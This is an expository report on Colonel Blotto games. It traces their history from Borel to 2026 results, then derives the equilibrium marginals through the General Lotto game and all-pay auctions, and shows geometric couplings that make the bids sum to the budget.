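# Colonel Blotto Games with Many Battlefields: How Equilibria Are Derived When Budgets and Battlefield Values Differ

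## The game and what was solved when

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players simultaneously divide fixed budgets among several battlefields. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, however small the margin, and the loser does not recover what it committed there. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) traces the game to a 1921 paper by the French mathematician Émile Borel and lists later uses, including parties spreading campaign money over districts, companies dividing a research budget among possible drugs, and advertisers competing for consumers. The name became standard after *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND Corporation memorandum, described a Colonel Blotto fighting an unnamed enemy over a set of hills.

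Good play in this game is usually random, which makes it hard to work out. A player has to decide how to randomise the bid on each battlefield, and then how to combine those random bids so that their total always fits the budget. Most known solutions address the two problems in that order.

### Rules and notation

The strong player has a budget of 1 and the weak player a budget of b, where b is above 0 and at most 1. There are n battlefields. Battlefield i has value v_i, and the values sum to 1. An allocation is one division of a budget, a list of n bids, none of them negative, whose total stays within the budget. The higher bid on a battlefield takes its value, and equal bids split it. If the strong player's bids are x_i and the weak player's are y_i, the weak player's payoff is

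Σ v_i · h(y_i, x_i),

where h is 1 if y_i is larger, 1/2 if the bids tie and 0 if y_i is smaller. The strong player gets the rest, so the two payoffs always add up to 1. Game theorists call such a game constant-sum.

Suppose three battlefields are worth 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, and the weak player's budget is b = 0.8. If the strong player bids (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the weak player bids (0.55, 0, 0.25), the weak player loses the second battlefield but wins the other two, for a total of 0.7. The player with the smaller budget can therefore win most of the value by spending it on the right battlefields.

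Unspent resources are worth nothing, so a player never does worse by spending everything. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, use these conventions, but others differ. Gross and Wagner score a won battlefield as a gain and a lost one as an equal loss, so an even game has value 0 on their scale and 1/2 on the one used here. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, call the weak player A, while Bichler and Ghosh call the strong player A. Kovenock and Roberson note that the tie rule makes no difference over much of the range of budgets but matters once the weak player's budget is small enough.

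### Why players randomise

Suppose both players have a budget of 1 and three battlefields are worth 1/3 each. If one player settles on (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the other can bid (0, 1/2, 1/2) and win the second and third battlefields. But that bid loses the first and third battlefields to (1/4, 0, 3/4), which in turn loses the first and second to (5/8, 3/8, 0).

When budgets are equal, a rival who foresees a fixed allocation can always beat it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show how: the rival copies the allocation, but abandons one battlefield where the player has bid something and spreads the amount saved evenly over the rest. This reply wins every battlefield but one, which is 2/3 of the value when there are three equal battlefields. In equilibrium, either player can secure 1/2 by randomising in the same way as the other, so both must get exactly 1/2. No equilibrium of this game can therefore contain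 a fixed allocation, since the rival could get 2/3 against it.

There are exceptions when the battlefields' values differ enough. For equal budgets and three battlefields, Gross and Wagner show that if one battlefield is worth more than the other two together, each side should send everything there. If the values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the opponent does this, a player who sends any of the budget elsewhere loses the 0.6 and can win at most 0.4.

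### Mixed strategies, marginals and the value

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations, each of which meets the budget. For example, with three equal battlefields and a budget of 1, a player could assign the bids 0, 1/3 and 2/3 to the battlefields, with all six orders equally likely.

The marginal distribution, or marginal, is the probability distribution of a player's bid on a single battlefield. Here the marginal is the same on every battlefield, with bids of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 each having probability 1/3. A bid with positive probability is called an atom, so all three of these bids are atoms.

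A coupling is a joint distribution of bids with given marginals. Many couplings share the same marginals, but most violate the budget constraint. If a player drew the three bids independently, the total would exceed 1 in 10 cases out of 27. The shuffle is a coupling whose total is always exactly 1. The same is true of a simpler coupling that uses only the three orders (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (2/3, 0, 1/3). Both give the same expected winnings against any given opponent, because expected winnings add across battlefields and the distribution of bids on each battlefield is the same. Roberson's work, and much of the economics that follows it, uses a copula, which is a function that joins the marginals into a joint distribution.

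An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players use the shuffle, each gets 1/2, but they are not in equilibrium. A bid of (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) beats both 0 and 1/3 on the first two battlefields and only 0 on the third, so it wins them with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and earns 5/9. No other reply earns more. Either player can therefore gain at most 5/9 − 1/2 = 1/18 by deviating. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε this way, so this pair is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/18.

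A rival can exploit the atoms by bidding slightly above them. If each bid is instead uniform between 0 and 2/3, a bid of x beats it with probability at most 3x/2. Each battlefield is worth 1/3, so a rival whose bids sum to 1 earns at most 1/2 on average. This bound holds against any mixed strategy with these marginals whose bids always sum to 1, and Gross and Wagner describe several ways to build one.

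The value of the game is the expected payoff that the weak player can guarantee and that the strong player can hold the weak player to. In the example above, it is 1/2. If the weak player's budget is cut to 0.3, the value drops to 0, because the strong player can bid 1/3 on every battlefield and win them all. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite von Neumann's minimax theorem for the fact that every equilibrium of a constant-sum game gives the same payoff. However, von Neumann proved the theorem for games with finitely many strategies, while a Blotto player has a continuum of them and the payoff jumps at ties. To cover such games, earlier authors used general existence theorems for games with these jumps, but Bichler and Ghosh found that the conditions of those theorems can fail in Blotto. They proved directly that the payoff the weak player can guarantee equals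 the payoff the strong player can hold the weak player to when both players agree on the value of each battlefield.

### Two meanings of "asymmetric values"

The phrase "asymmetric values" can mean that the battlefields differ in value or that the players disagree about what each battlefield is worth. Kovenock and Roberson call values "heterogeneous across battlefields" in the first case and "asymmetric across players" in the second. In this report, "common values" means that both players put the same value on each battlefield, even if the battlefields differ from one another, and "player-specific values" means that the players may value the same battlefield differently.

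Suppose both players value three battlefields at 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5. Their payoffs always sum to 1, and the game has a value. If the weak player instead values them at 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, the game is no longer constant-sum and has no single value. When each player wins its favourite battlefield and they tie on the middle one, both get 0.65, for a total of 1.3. When each wins the battlefield it values least and they again tie on the middle one, both get 0.35, for a total of 0.7. Kovenock and Roberson found regions of budgets and player-specific values where the game has several equilibria with different payoffs.

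"Symmetric" on its own usually refers to budgets. A paper on the symmetric Blotto game may well have battlefields of very different worth.

### From 1921 to 2026

*A Tactical Lobbying Game* (Young 1978) describes Borel's own example, in which an aggressor and a defender with equal forces contest three points. Ties aside, each side takes one or two points, so it makes little difference whether the aggressor wants as many points as possible or a majority.

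Later writers disagree about whether Borel also solved the game in 1921. Paarporn and Marden say he derived equilibrium strategies that year for equal budgets and three equal battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson say the game "originates with Borel (1921)" but credit the three-battlefield solution to a 1938 book by Borel and Jean Ville. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also date the solution to 1938 and say the 1921 paper introduced the game "without a general solution". *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) puts the gap between the problem and its solution at 17 years.

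*Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives another account, in which Borel showed in 1921 that the whole-number game has a solution in fixed allocations whenever both players have fewer than seven units. This cannot be right for three equal battlefields. With four or more units, some battlefield holds at least two, and a rival who copies the allocation but moves two units from that battlefield to the others, one to each, wins both. For the three-battlefield equilibrium, 1938 is the safer date, though all these accounts are second-hand and "without a general solution" does not rule out a partial one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit the 1921 paper with the first description of pure and mixed strategies in game theory.

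In 1950 Gross and Wagner solved the two-battlefield game for all budgets and all common values. For equal budgets, they also solved the game with three battlefields of any common values and with any number of battlefields of equal value. A RAND sequel, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, which Kovenock and Roberson credit to Gross alone, gave a method for the general equal-budget case. Gross and Wagner also suspected that every solution for three equal battlefields and equal budgets has uniform marginals, but could not prove it. Bichler and Ghosh credit Roberson with the proof, more than fifty years later.

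*The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) was the first paper to solve the game for unequal budgets on three or more battlefields. It separated the choice of marginals from the task of joining them, and found the equilibrium payoffs for every ratio of budgets. All battlefields have the same value, and a player's payoff is the proportion of them that the player wins. The paper does not cover battlefields of unequal value, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Those results came from other researchers and from Roberson's later work with Dan Kovenock.

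Progress on the case where both budgets and battlefield values differ was piecemeal. Schwartz and colleagues obtained a partial result in 2014, but Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022) judge in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* that its assumptions essentially bring back equal values. Kovenock and Roberson solved the General Lotto game, where players must meet their budgets only on average, for all budgets and even for player-specific values. Their solution carries over to Blotto when each pair of values recurs on enough battlefields. Perchet and colleagues removed the need for repetition. For common values, they showed that the Lotto marginals can be coupled if and only if no battlefield is worth more than b/2. When b = 0.8, values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 meet this condition, but values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 do not.

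In November 2026, Bichler and Ghosh gave a fast method for finding exact equilibria under that b/2 condition. They also gave an approximation scheme that finds an ε-equilibrium in every common-value game, for any ε > 0.

| Budgets | Values | Battlefields | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Common | 2 | Solved: Gross and Wagner |
| Equal | All equal | 3 | Solved: Borel and Ville |
| Equal | All equal | 3 or more | Solved: Gross and Wagner |
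| Equal | Common, may differ | 3 or more | Solved: *The Symmetric Blotto Game* |
| Unequal | All equal | 3 or more | Solved: Roberson |
| Unequal | Common, none above b/2 | 3 or more | Solved: Perchet and colleagues; exact sampling by Bichler and Ghosh |
| Unequal | Common and differing, some above b/2 | 3 or more | ε-equilibria in general: Bichler and Ghosh |
| Any | Player-specific | 3 or more | Solved under conditions: Kovenock and Roberson; Perchet and colleagues |

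All of these results assume that players can divide their resource as finely as they like. When the resource comes in whole units, such as soldiers, explicit solutions are scarcer, and *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) describes the general case as still largely unknown.

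## Why each battlefield can be analysed separately

With ten battlefields, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over lists of ten bids, which is awkward to optimise directly. The problem becomes manageable because a player's payoff is a sum with one term per battlefield, and each term depends only on the two bids made there.

### Payoffs depend on the marginals, feasibility on the whole allocation

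Write X_i for the strong player's random bid on battlefield i and Y_i for the weak player's. The weak player's expected payoff is

E[Σ v_i · h(Y_i, X_i)] = Σ v_i · E[h(Y_i, X_i)],

where E stands for the average over both players' random choices. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated. They usually are correlated here, since a player who bids high on one battlefield has less left for the others. Each term on the right contains one bid from each player, and the players choose independently, so the distribution of X_i and the distribution of Y_i are enough to work it out. How X_i varies with the strong player's other bids makes no difference.

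Let F_i(y) be the probability that the strong player bids y or less on battlefield i. If the strong player has no atom at y, a bid of y earns the weak player v_i · F_i(y) on average. If there is an atom, the tie rule gives each side half of its probability. Bichler and Ghosh also show that small errors in the marginals change payoffs only slightly. If the cumulative probabilities of two strategies never differ by more than δ on any battlefield, replacing one strategy with the other changes the opponent's expected payoff by at most δ.

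Unlike payoffs, the budget constraint depends on how a player's bids on different battlefields are combined. In the earlier example with bids of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, an opponent with a given strategy earns the same whether the player shuffles the bids or draws them independently, but only shuffling always keeps the player within the budget.

### The General Lotto game

The General Lotto game removes this difficulty by requiring each player to meet the budget only on average:

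Σ E[X_i] ≤ 1 and Σ E[Y_i] ≤ b.

The rest of the game is unchanged. The budget constraint now involves only the average bid on each battlefield, so both the payoffs and the constraint depend only on the marginal distributions of the bids. As Kovenock and Roberson point out, a Lotto player can join these marginals with any copula, and drawing each bid independently works as well as any other choice.

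A budget that holds only on average is natural for a gambler, though it sounds odd for a colonel with a fixed army, and an early version of the game was about gambling. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 1980, reprinted 2011) considers two investors who each start with one unit of capital and want to finish with more money than the other. Before investing, each may exchange the capital for any fair gamble, meaning a random amount that is never negative and averages no more than 1. Keeping the 1 is a poor choice, because a rival can almost always finish ahead by taking a gamble that pays 1.01 with probability of about 99% and nothing otherwise. The best choice for both is a gamble that pays an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

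Bell and Cover's *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988) extends this to unequal capital. When one gambler has capital 1 and the other has a smaller amount b, the richer gambler still draws uniformly between 0 and 2. The poorer gambler risks all its capital, ending with nothing with probability 1 − b and otherwise with an amount drawn uniformly from the same range.

Political economists arrived at the same mathematics by studying elections. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) models candidates who each choose a distribution and draw an offer for every voter from it. Offers must be nonnegative and average 1. Each voter is in effect a small battlefield. Kovenock and Roberson note that with a continuum of identical battlefields, a budget that must hold only on average becomes an ordinary budget, because the distribution of bids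 then describes how the player divides the resource across the battlefields.

In *Campaign spending regulation in a model of redistributive politics*, Sahuguet and Persico (2006) assume that voters can favour one party over the other regardless of what the parties promise. The less favoured party has more reason to court a minority and give nothing to a fraction of the electorate. This corresponds to the poorer gambler's chance of ending with nothing. Kovenock and Roberson credit Sahuguet and Persico with the Lotto payoffs for unequal budgets, although Bell and Cover had already stated in 1988 the strategies for a single contest.

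The name "General Lotto" came later, from the whole-number version of the game. Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (2008) introduced and solved a class of integer-valued General Lotto games and used the results to analyse discrete Blotto. According to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), Hart connected the two through an intermediate "Colonel Lotto" game, in which players in effect use only strategies that treat all battlefields alike. Hart's *Allocation Games with Caps* (2016) describes the continuous version, in which each player chooses a distribution on the nonnegative numbers with a given average and tries to maximise the probability of drawing the higher number.

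### Each battlefield as an all-pay auction

In the Lotto game, the weak player chooses the marginals of its bids to maximise

Σ v_i · E[F_i(Y_i)], subject to Σ E[Y_i] ≤ b.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price on the resource. Let λ_W be the weak player's price per unit. The player then maximises

Σ E[v_i · F_i(Y_i) − λ_W · Y_i] + λ_W · b,

and the right price is the one at which it is willing to spend exactly b. Mathematicians call λ_W a Lagrange multiplier. The last term is a constant, so the problem breaks into n separate ones. On battlefield i, the weak player looks for bids y that make

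v_i · F_i(y) − λ_W · y

as large as possible. The strong player does the same with its own price, λ_S.

A bidder makes the same calculation in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) lists lobbying and research races among the uses of this model, since the losers in those contests do not get their effort back either. No money changes hands in a Blotto or Lotto game, so the price measures what a unit of resource could have earned on another battlefield, and therefore how much the player's payoff would rise per unit of a small increase in its budget.

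An equilibrium of the auction also gives an equilibrium of the Lotto game in which each player's budget equals its average bid in the auction. Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, prove this for whole-number bids, and their short argument also works for divisible ones. In an auction equilibrium, no bidder gains by switching to another distribution of bids. If the new distribution has the same average bid, the expected cost is unchanged, so the switch cannot raise the chance of winning, which is what a Lotto equilibrium requires. Dziubiński and Jahn credit Myerson, as well as Sahuguet and Persico, with using this connection to solve the continuous Lotto game.

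### Why the bids are uniform

Suppose a battlefield is worth 0.4 and the strong player spends an average of 0.4 on it by always bidding between 0.3 and 0.5. The weak player is then sure to win it by bidding 0.5, ignoring ties. If the weak player has an average of 0.32 to spend here, it can bid 0.5 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256.

Now suppose the strong player keeps the same average but spreads the bids evenly between 0 and 0.8. A bid of y by the weak player in that range wins with probability y/0.8, so each extra unit bid within the range adds the same chance of winning. An average bid of 0.32 therefore wins with probability 0.4, which is worth 0.16, and no other distribution of bids with that average does better.

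The general argument runs through indifference. A player who randomises over a range of bids must do equally well with all of them, or it would drop the worse ones. For the weak player this means that

v_i · F_i(y) − λ_W · y = constant

across the range. F_i therefore rises in a straight line with slope λ_W/v_i, and a cumulative distribution that rises in a straight line is a uniform distribution. Note whose distribution this is. The weak player's indifference determines how the strong player must bid, and the strong player's indifference determines how the weak player must bid.

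Neither player can have an atom at a positive bid. If one did, the other would avoid bidding exactly there or just below, because bidding slightly higher would make its chance of winning jump while using almost no extra resources. The first player could then lower its bid a little and save resources without losing more often. The range of bids can't have a gap either, since a player bidding at the top of the gap could drop to the bottom and win as often. Both players therefore bid over the same range, from 0 up to some highest bid t_i. At most one of them can have an atom at 0, because if both did, either could break the tie with a tiny bid.

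### The marginals for common values

At the highest bid t_i a player is certain to win, so the weak player's constant is v_i − λ_W · t_i. Following the straight line down to a bid of 0 gives the probability that the strong player bids nothing:

F_i(0) = 1 − λ_W · t_i / v_i.

Similarly, the weak player bids nothing with probability 1 − λ_S · t_i / v_i. Neither player's probability of bidding nothing can be negative, and at least one must be zero, so t_i equals v_i divided by the larger of the two λ values.

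The weak player's price must be at least as high as the strong player's. Otherwise, on every battlefield, the strong player would sometimes bid 0 and would spend less on average than the weak player. Hence t_i = v_i/λ_W. The strong player bids uniformly from 0 to t_i. The weak player bids 0 with probability 1 − λ_S/λ_W and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range.

Baye and colleagues give the same solution for two bidders who value a prize at different amounts, and credit it to Hillman and Riley. The bidder with the lower valuation sometimes stays out, and its expected profit is zero. The other bidder's expected profit is the difference between the valuations. The auction has only one equilibrium with two bidders, but can have a continuum of equilibria with three or more.

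The budgets now determine the prices. A uniform bid between 0 and v_i/λ_W averages v_i/(2λ_W). Summing over all battlefields, the strong player spends 1/(2λ_W) on average, and setting this equal to its budget of 1 gives λ_W = 1/2. The highest bid is therefore 2v_i. The weak player's average spending is a fraction λ_S/λ_W of the strong player's, so this fraction must equal b, and λ_S = b/2. The Lotto marginals for common values are:

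- The strong player bids uniformly on [0, 2v_i].
- The weak player bids 0 with probability 1 − b, and otherwise uniformly on [0, 2v_i].

Kovenock and Roberson prove that these are the only equilibrium marginals of the Lotto game with common values. Each battlefield is a scaled copy of Bell and Cover's contest, in which the strong player's bids average v_i and the weak player's average b · v_i. Bids grow in proportion to a battlefield's value, but the weak player's chance of staying away does not depend on that value. With b = 0.8, the weak player stays away from each battlefield 20% of the time. This uniform chance depends on common values. When players disagree about what battlefields are worth, the two prices still apply everywhere, but the strong player can be the one that sometimes stays away.

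An extra unit of resource is worth 1/2 to the weak player and b/2 to the strong one, so a small addition helps the weak player more unless the budgets are equal.

### One battlefield in numbers

Let b = 0.8 and the battlefield values be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. On the first battlefield, the strong player bids uniformly between 0 and 0.8. The weak player bids zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. The weak player wins half the time when it bids more than zero, or 40% of the time overall, so it earns 0.16 on average. The strong player earns the remaining 0.24.

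The table shows what single bids on this battlefield earn against the other player's marginal. The cost is the bid times the player's price, which is 0.5 for the weak player and 0.4 for the strong one.

| Bid | Weak player: chance of winning | Value won minus cost | Strong player: chance of winning | Value won minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 |
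| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 | 1 | 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 1 | 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 |

The weak player breaks even on every bid from 0 to 0.8, so it is content to stay out some of the time. The strong player makes 0.08 on every positive bid up to 0.8. It does worse with a bid of exactly 0, which only ties with a rival who has stayed out, whereas the smallest positive bid would beat that rival. Going above 0.8 wastes resources for both players, since 0.8 is already certain to win. (In the Blotto game the weak player could not bid 1.0 in any case.)

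Over the three battlefields, the weak player wins 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.4, half of its budget. Its net result is zero because that figure subtracts the price of the resources it uses, but the price was only a device for dividing up the budget, and the resources have no other use.

### Two bounds that prove the equilibrium

The derivation used prices and indifference to find the marginals. Checking that they form an equilibrium is much simpler, and Bichler and Ghosh do so using one bound for each player.

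Suppose the strong player uses its Lotto marginals and the weak player replies with any allocation (y_1, …, y_n). On battlefield i the weak player wins with probability y_i/(2v_i), or with certainty if y_i is above 2v_i. In either case the probability is at most y_i/(2v_i), so the battlefield yields at most v_i · y_i/(2v_i) = y_i/2. Adding up,

weak player's payoff ≤ Σ y_i/2 ≤ b/2.

Each range's length is proportional to its battlefield's value so that the values cancel. The weak player then earns at most 1/2 from each unit of resource, whichever battlefield it goes to.

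Now suppose the weak player uses its Lotto marginals and the strong player replies with (x_1, …, x_n). A positive bid beats the weak player whenever the weak player has stayed out, which has probability 1 − b, and some of the time when it has not. The overall chance of winning is at most (1 − b) + b · x_i/(2v_i). A bid of 0 does no better than this, since it gets only half of the ties. Multiplying by v_i and adding up,

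strong player's payoff ≤ (1 − b) + (b/2) · Σ x_i ≤ 1 − b/2.

The slopes of the two bounds are 1/2 and b/2, which are also the two prices. The bounds add up to 1, the total value at stake, so when both players use these marginals, each gets exactly its bound and neither can gain by changing strategy. The value of the Lotto game is b/2.

Both bounds are linear in the bids, so they also apply to a player who randomises and meets the budget only on average. Such a player's expected payoff depends on its average total bid just as a fixed allocation's payoff depends on its total bid.

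### Why the proof carries over to Blotto

The two bounds hold however a player couples the Lotto marginals, and they cover every allocation within the opponent's budget. A Blotto player has fewer possible deviations than a Lotto player, because every strategy that always meets the budget also meets it on average. If both players can couple their Lotto marginals without ever exceeding their budgets, the resulting strategies are therefore also an equilibrium of the Blotto game, and its value is again b/2.

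If a coupling of the Lotto marginals never exceeds either player's budget, each player must spend the whole budget on every draw. The marginals give average totals of exactly 1 and b, which are the two budgets, and as Bichler and Ghosh observe, a total that never exceeds its average must always equal it.

That is not always possible, because the weak player sometimes bids close to 2v_i on battlefield i, and this bid alone must fit within b. No battlefield can therefore be worth more than b/2, which is the condition that Perchet and colleagues found for common values. With three equal battlefields and b = 0.3, for example, the Lotto marginals include bids of up to 2/3, more than twice the weak player's budget. The weak player's value is 0.15 in the Lotto game but 0 in Blotto, where the strong player wins everything by bidding 1/3 on each battlefield. Bidding this way in the Lotto game would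 be a mistake, because the weak player could bid slightly more than 1/3 on all three battlefields almost 30% of the time, bid nothing otherwise, and win nearly 0.3 on average.

The Blotto game can also have equilibria with other marginals, even when the Lotto marginals fit its budget constraint. Suppose there are two battlefields of equal value and the players have equal budgets. If both spend everything, either each wins one battlefield or they tie on both, so each gets 1/2. Any pair of strategies that spends the full budgets is therefore an equilibrium, including fixed allocations. The uniqueness that Kovenock and Roberson prove for the Lotto game does not automatically carry over, because players have fewer possible deviations in the Blotto game.

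### When players want a majority

Analysing each battlefield separately requires that the payoff add up the battlefields' values, but not that the higher bid always win. Duffy and Matros (2015) study Blotto games in which a lottery decides each battlefield and spending more improves a player's odds. For a player who wants to maximise total value, the expected payoff is still a sum of terms that each involve one battlefield, although the terms and the optimal bids are different.

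However, a battlefield has no fixed value v_i when a player's goal is to win more than half of the battlefields, because its worth depends on the results elsewhere. Another win adds nothing once the player has a majority, and a player who falls one short gains nothing from the battlefields it did win.

The coupling now affects the payoff as well as the budget. Suppose there are five equal battlefields, both players have a budget of 1, and one of them bids 1/5 everywhere. The other player considers two strategies:

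- Pick three battlefields at random and bid 1/4 on each.
- Toss a coin, and bid 1/4 on four random battlefields if it lands heads and on two random battlefields if it lands tails.

Both strategies stay within the budget and bid 1/4 on any given battlefield with probability 3/5 and 0 otherwise, so they have the same marginals. Each wins three battlefields on average, so a player who cares about total value is indifferent between them. But the first strategy always wins a majority and the second does so only half of the time, so the marginals alone don't determine the probability of winning a majority.

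Paarporn and Marden treat objectives of this kind, including all-or-nothing outcomes in networks, as a research direction of their own.

The two aims agree in Borel's example, with three equal battlefields and equal budgets. Neither player can win all three when both spend everything, because outbidding the rival on every battlefield would take a larger total. Ties aside, a player's share of the value is therefore

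1/3 + 1/3 × (1 if the player has a majority, 0 if not),

and whatever raises the expected share also raises the chance of a majority. Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, describes the classic game as a contest to win two battlefields out of three, and its equilibrium marginals are the ones derived above for total value, uniform between 0 and 2/3. Ties cause no trouble there, since any given bid matches a uniform one with probability zero.

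The agreement no longer holds once the budgets differ, because the strong player can then win all three battlefields. With b = 0.8, the Lotto marginals give the weak player 0.4 of the value, or 1.2 battlefields on average. On the arithmetic alone, it could reach that average by winning two battlefields 60% of the time and none otherwise, or by winning one battlefield 80% of the time and two the other 20%. Its chance of winning a majority is 60% in the first case and 20% in the second.

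## How bids are made to add up when budgets are equal

When the players have equal budgets, b = 1 and their Lotto marginals are the same: each bids uniformly between 0 and 2v_i on battlefield i. To turn these marginals into a Blotto strategy, a player has to draw bids X_1, …, X_n so that

- each X_i is uniform on [0, 2v_i], and
- X_1 + … + X_n = 1 on every draw.

Any coupling that keeps the required marginals and makes the bids always sum to the budget is an equilibrium strategy, because the two bounds in the last section hold for every coupling. Probabilists call marginals jointly mixable when such a coupling exists.

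If the bids are drawn independently, their total exceeds the budget of 1 half of the time, because each bid is as likely to land a given distance above v_i as the same distance below it. With three equal battlefields, the total has a standard deviation of 1/3, so the overspending is often large. Scaling the bids to fit the budget doesn't help, because it changes the marginals. For example, a draw of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1) would become (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), and 0.75 lies outside the range from 0 to 2/3.

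The bids therefore have to offset one another. With three equal battlefields, X_1 + X_2 always equals 1 − X_3, so this sum has the same variance as a single bid. This requires X_1 and X_2 to have a correlation of −1/2.

### A hemisphere over a triangle

Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, trace the first solutions to a course that Borel gave at the University of Paris in 1936–37, which Ville edited for publication in 1938. Borel gave two solutions for three equal battlefields. One of them goes as follows:

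1. Draw an equilateral triangle of height 1 and the largest circle that fits inside it, which has radius r = 1/3.
2. Place a hemisphere on the circle and choose a point R on its surface, with every patch of equal area equally likely.
3. Drop R straight down to a point P inside the triangle.
4. Bid the distances h_1, h_2 and h_3 from P to the three sides.

To see that the bids always sum to 1, join P to the three corners. This cuts the triangle into three smaller ones, each with a full side of length s as its base and one of the distances as its height. Their areas add up to the area of the whole triangle:

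½ · s · (h_1 + h_2 + h_3) = ½ · s · 1.

To see that each bid is uniform, imagine a vertical wall standing on one side of the triangle. R is directly above P, so it is as far from the wall as P is from the side. The points of a full sphere within a distance h of the wall form a cap of height h, and a cap's area is 2πrh, a result that goes back to Archimedes. The hemisphere contains half of the cap and half of the sphere, so the chance that R lies within h of the wall is

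πrh / 2πr² = h/2r.

This rises linearly from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 2r = 2/3, as it should for a uniform bid.

Choosing P uniformly within the circle would make bids close to 0 and 2/3 too rare, because the parts of the circle nearest to a side and farthest from it are narrow. The hemisphere corrects for this because it is steep near its rim, so more of the points land near the edge of the circle. The area within half a radius of the center makes up 25% of the circle but receives only 13% of the draws.

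The same fact about caps makes the strategy easy to carry out, because it implies that R's height above the triangle is also uniform. A player can draw that height, as a fraction z of the radius, and a compass direction θ. The distances are then

h_i = r · (1 − √(1 − z²) · cos(θ − θ_i)),

where θ_i is the direction from the centre to the point where the circle touches side i. For an equilateral triangle these directions are 0°, 120° and 240°. Suppose the player draws z = 0.6 and θ = 20°. The square root is 0.8, and the bids are

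- (1 − 0.8 · cos 20°)/3 = 0.08,
- (1 − 0.8 · cos 100°)/3 = 0.38,
- (1 − 0.8 · cos 220°)/3 = 0.54.

### More battlefields of equal value

Gross and Wagner extended the method to n equal battlefields by replacing the triangle with a regular n-sided polygon. If its inscribed circle has radius 1/n, the distances sum to n · 1/n = 1 by the area argument, and each distance is uniform between 0 and 2/n by the wall argument. The formula for the bids stays the same, except that the directions θ_i are spaced 360°/n apart.

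With more than three battlefields, the polygon ties the bids together more tightly than the game requires. The correlation between two bids equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. With ten battlefields it is 0.81 for neighbouring sides and −1 for opposite sides, whose bids always total 1/5. Laslier and Picard note that, even for large n, two of the bids are enough to work out all the others. (The two sides must not be parallel.)

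The battlefields can be arranged around the polygon in any order. For n battlefields there are (n − 1)!/2 arrangements, or 181,440 for ten battlefields. Each arrangement gives an equilibrium strategy, and so does choosing an arrangement at random before drawing the point.

### Battlefields of different value

For three battlefields of different value, Gross and Wagner use a triangle whose sides have lengths v_1, v_2 and v_3. They again choose P with a hemisphere over the inscribed circle, and divide the budget in proportion to the areas of the three small triangles. The sides add up to 1, so the whole triangle has area r/2. The small triangle on side i has area v_i · h_i/2, so the bid is

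x_i = v_i · h_i / r.

Since h_i is uniform between 0 and 2r, x_i is uniform between 0 and 2v_i.

The triangle construction also works for more than three battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson describe the method and credit it to *The Symmetric Blotto Game* and to Laslier (2002), in *How two-party competition treats minorities*. The player sorts the battlefields into three groups, each worth less than 1/2 in total, and draws a triangle whose side lengths are the group totals. If battlefield j belongs to the group on side A, its bid is v_j · h_A / r. All battlefields in that group share the distance h_A, so their bids are proportional to their values.

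Suppose five battlefields are worth 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. One possible grouping is

- A: 0.30 and 0.10, total 0.40,
- B: 0.20 and 0.15, total 0.35,
- C: 0.25 alone.

A triangle with sides A = 0.40, B = 0.35 and C = 0.25 has an inscribed circle of radius r = 0.087. The circle touches side A at 0°, side B at 142° and side C at 240°. If the player draws z = 0.6 and θ = 60°, P is 0.6r from side A, 0.886r from side B and 1.8r from side C.

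| Value | Group | Distance divided by r | Bid | Highest possible bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 0.600 | 0.180 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | A | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | B | 0.886 | 0.177 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | B | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | C | 1.800 | 0.450 | 0.50 |

The bids total 1. On this draw, the player bids high on the battlefield in group C and low on the other four. On another draw, the player could do the reverse.

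When every battlefield is worth less than 1/2, suitable groups are easy to find by starting with each battlefield as its own group and repeatedly merging the two least valuable groups until three remain. While there are five or more groups, the two least valuable are worth at most 2/5 together. With four groups, the two least valuable are worth less than 1/2 together unless all four are equal in value.

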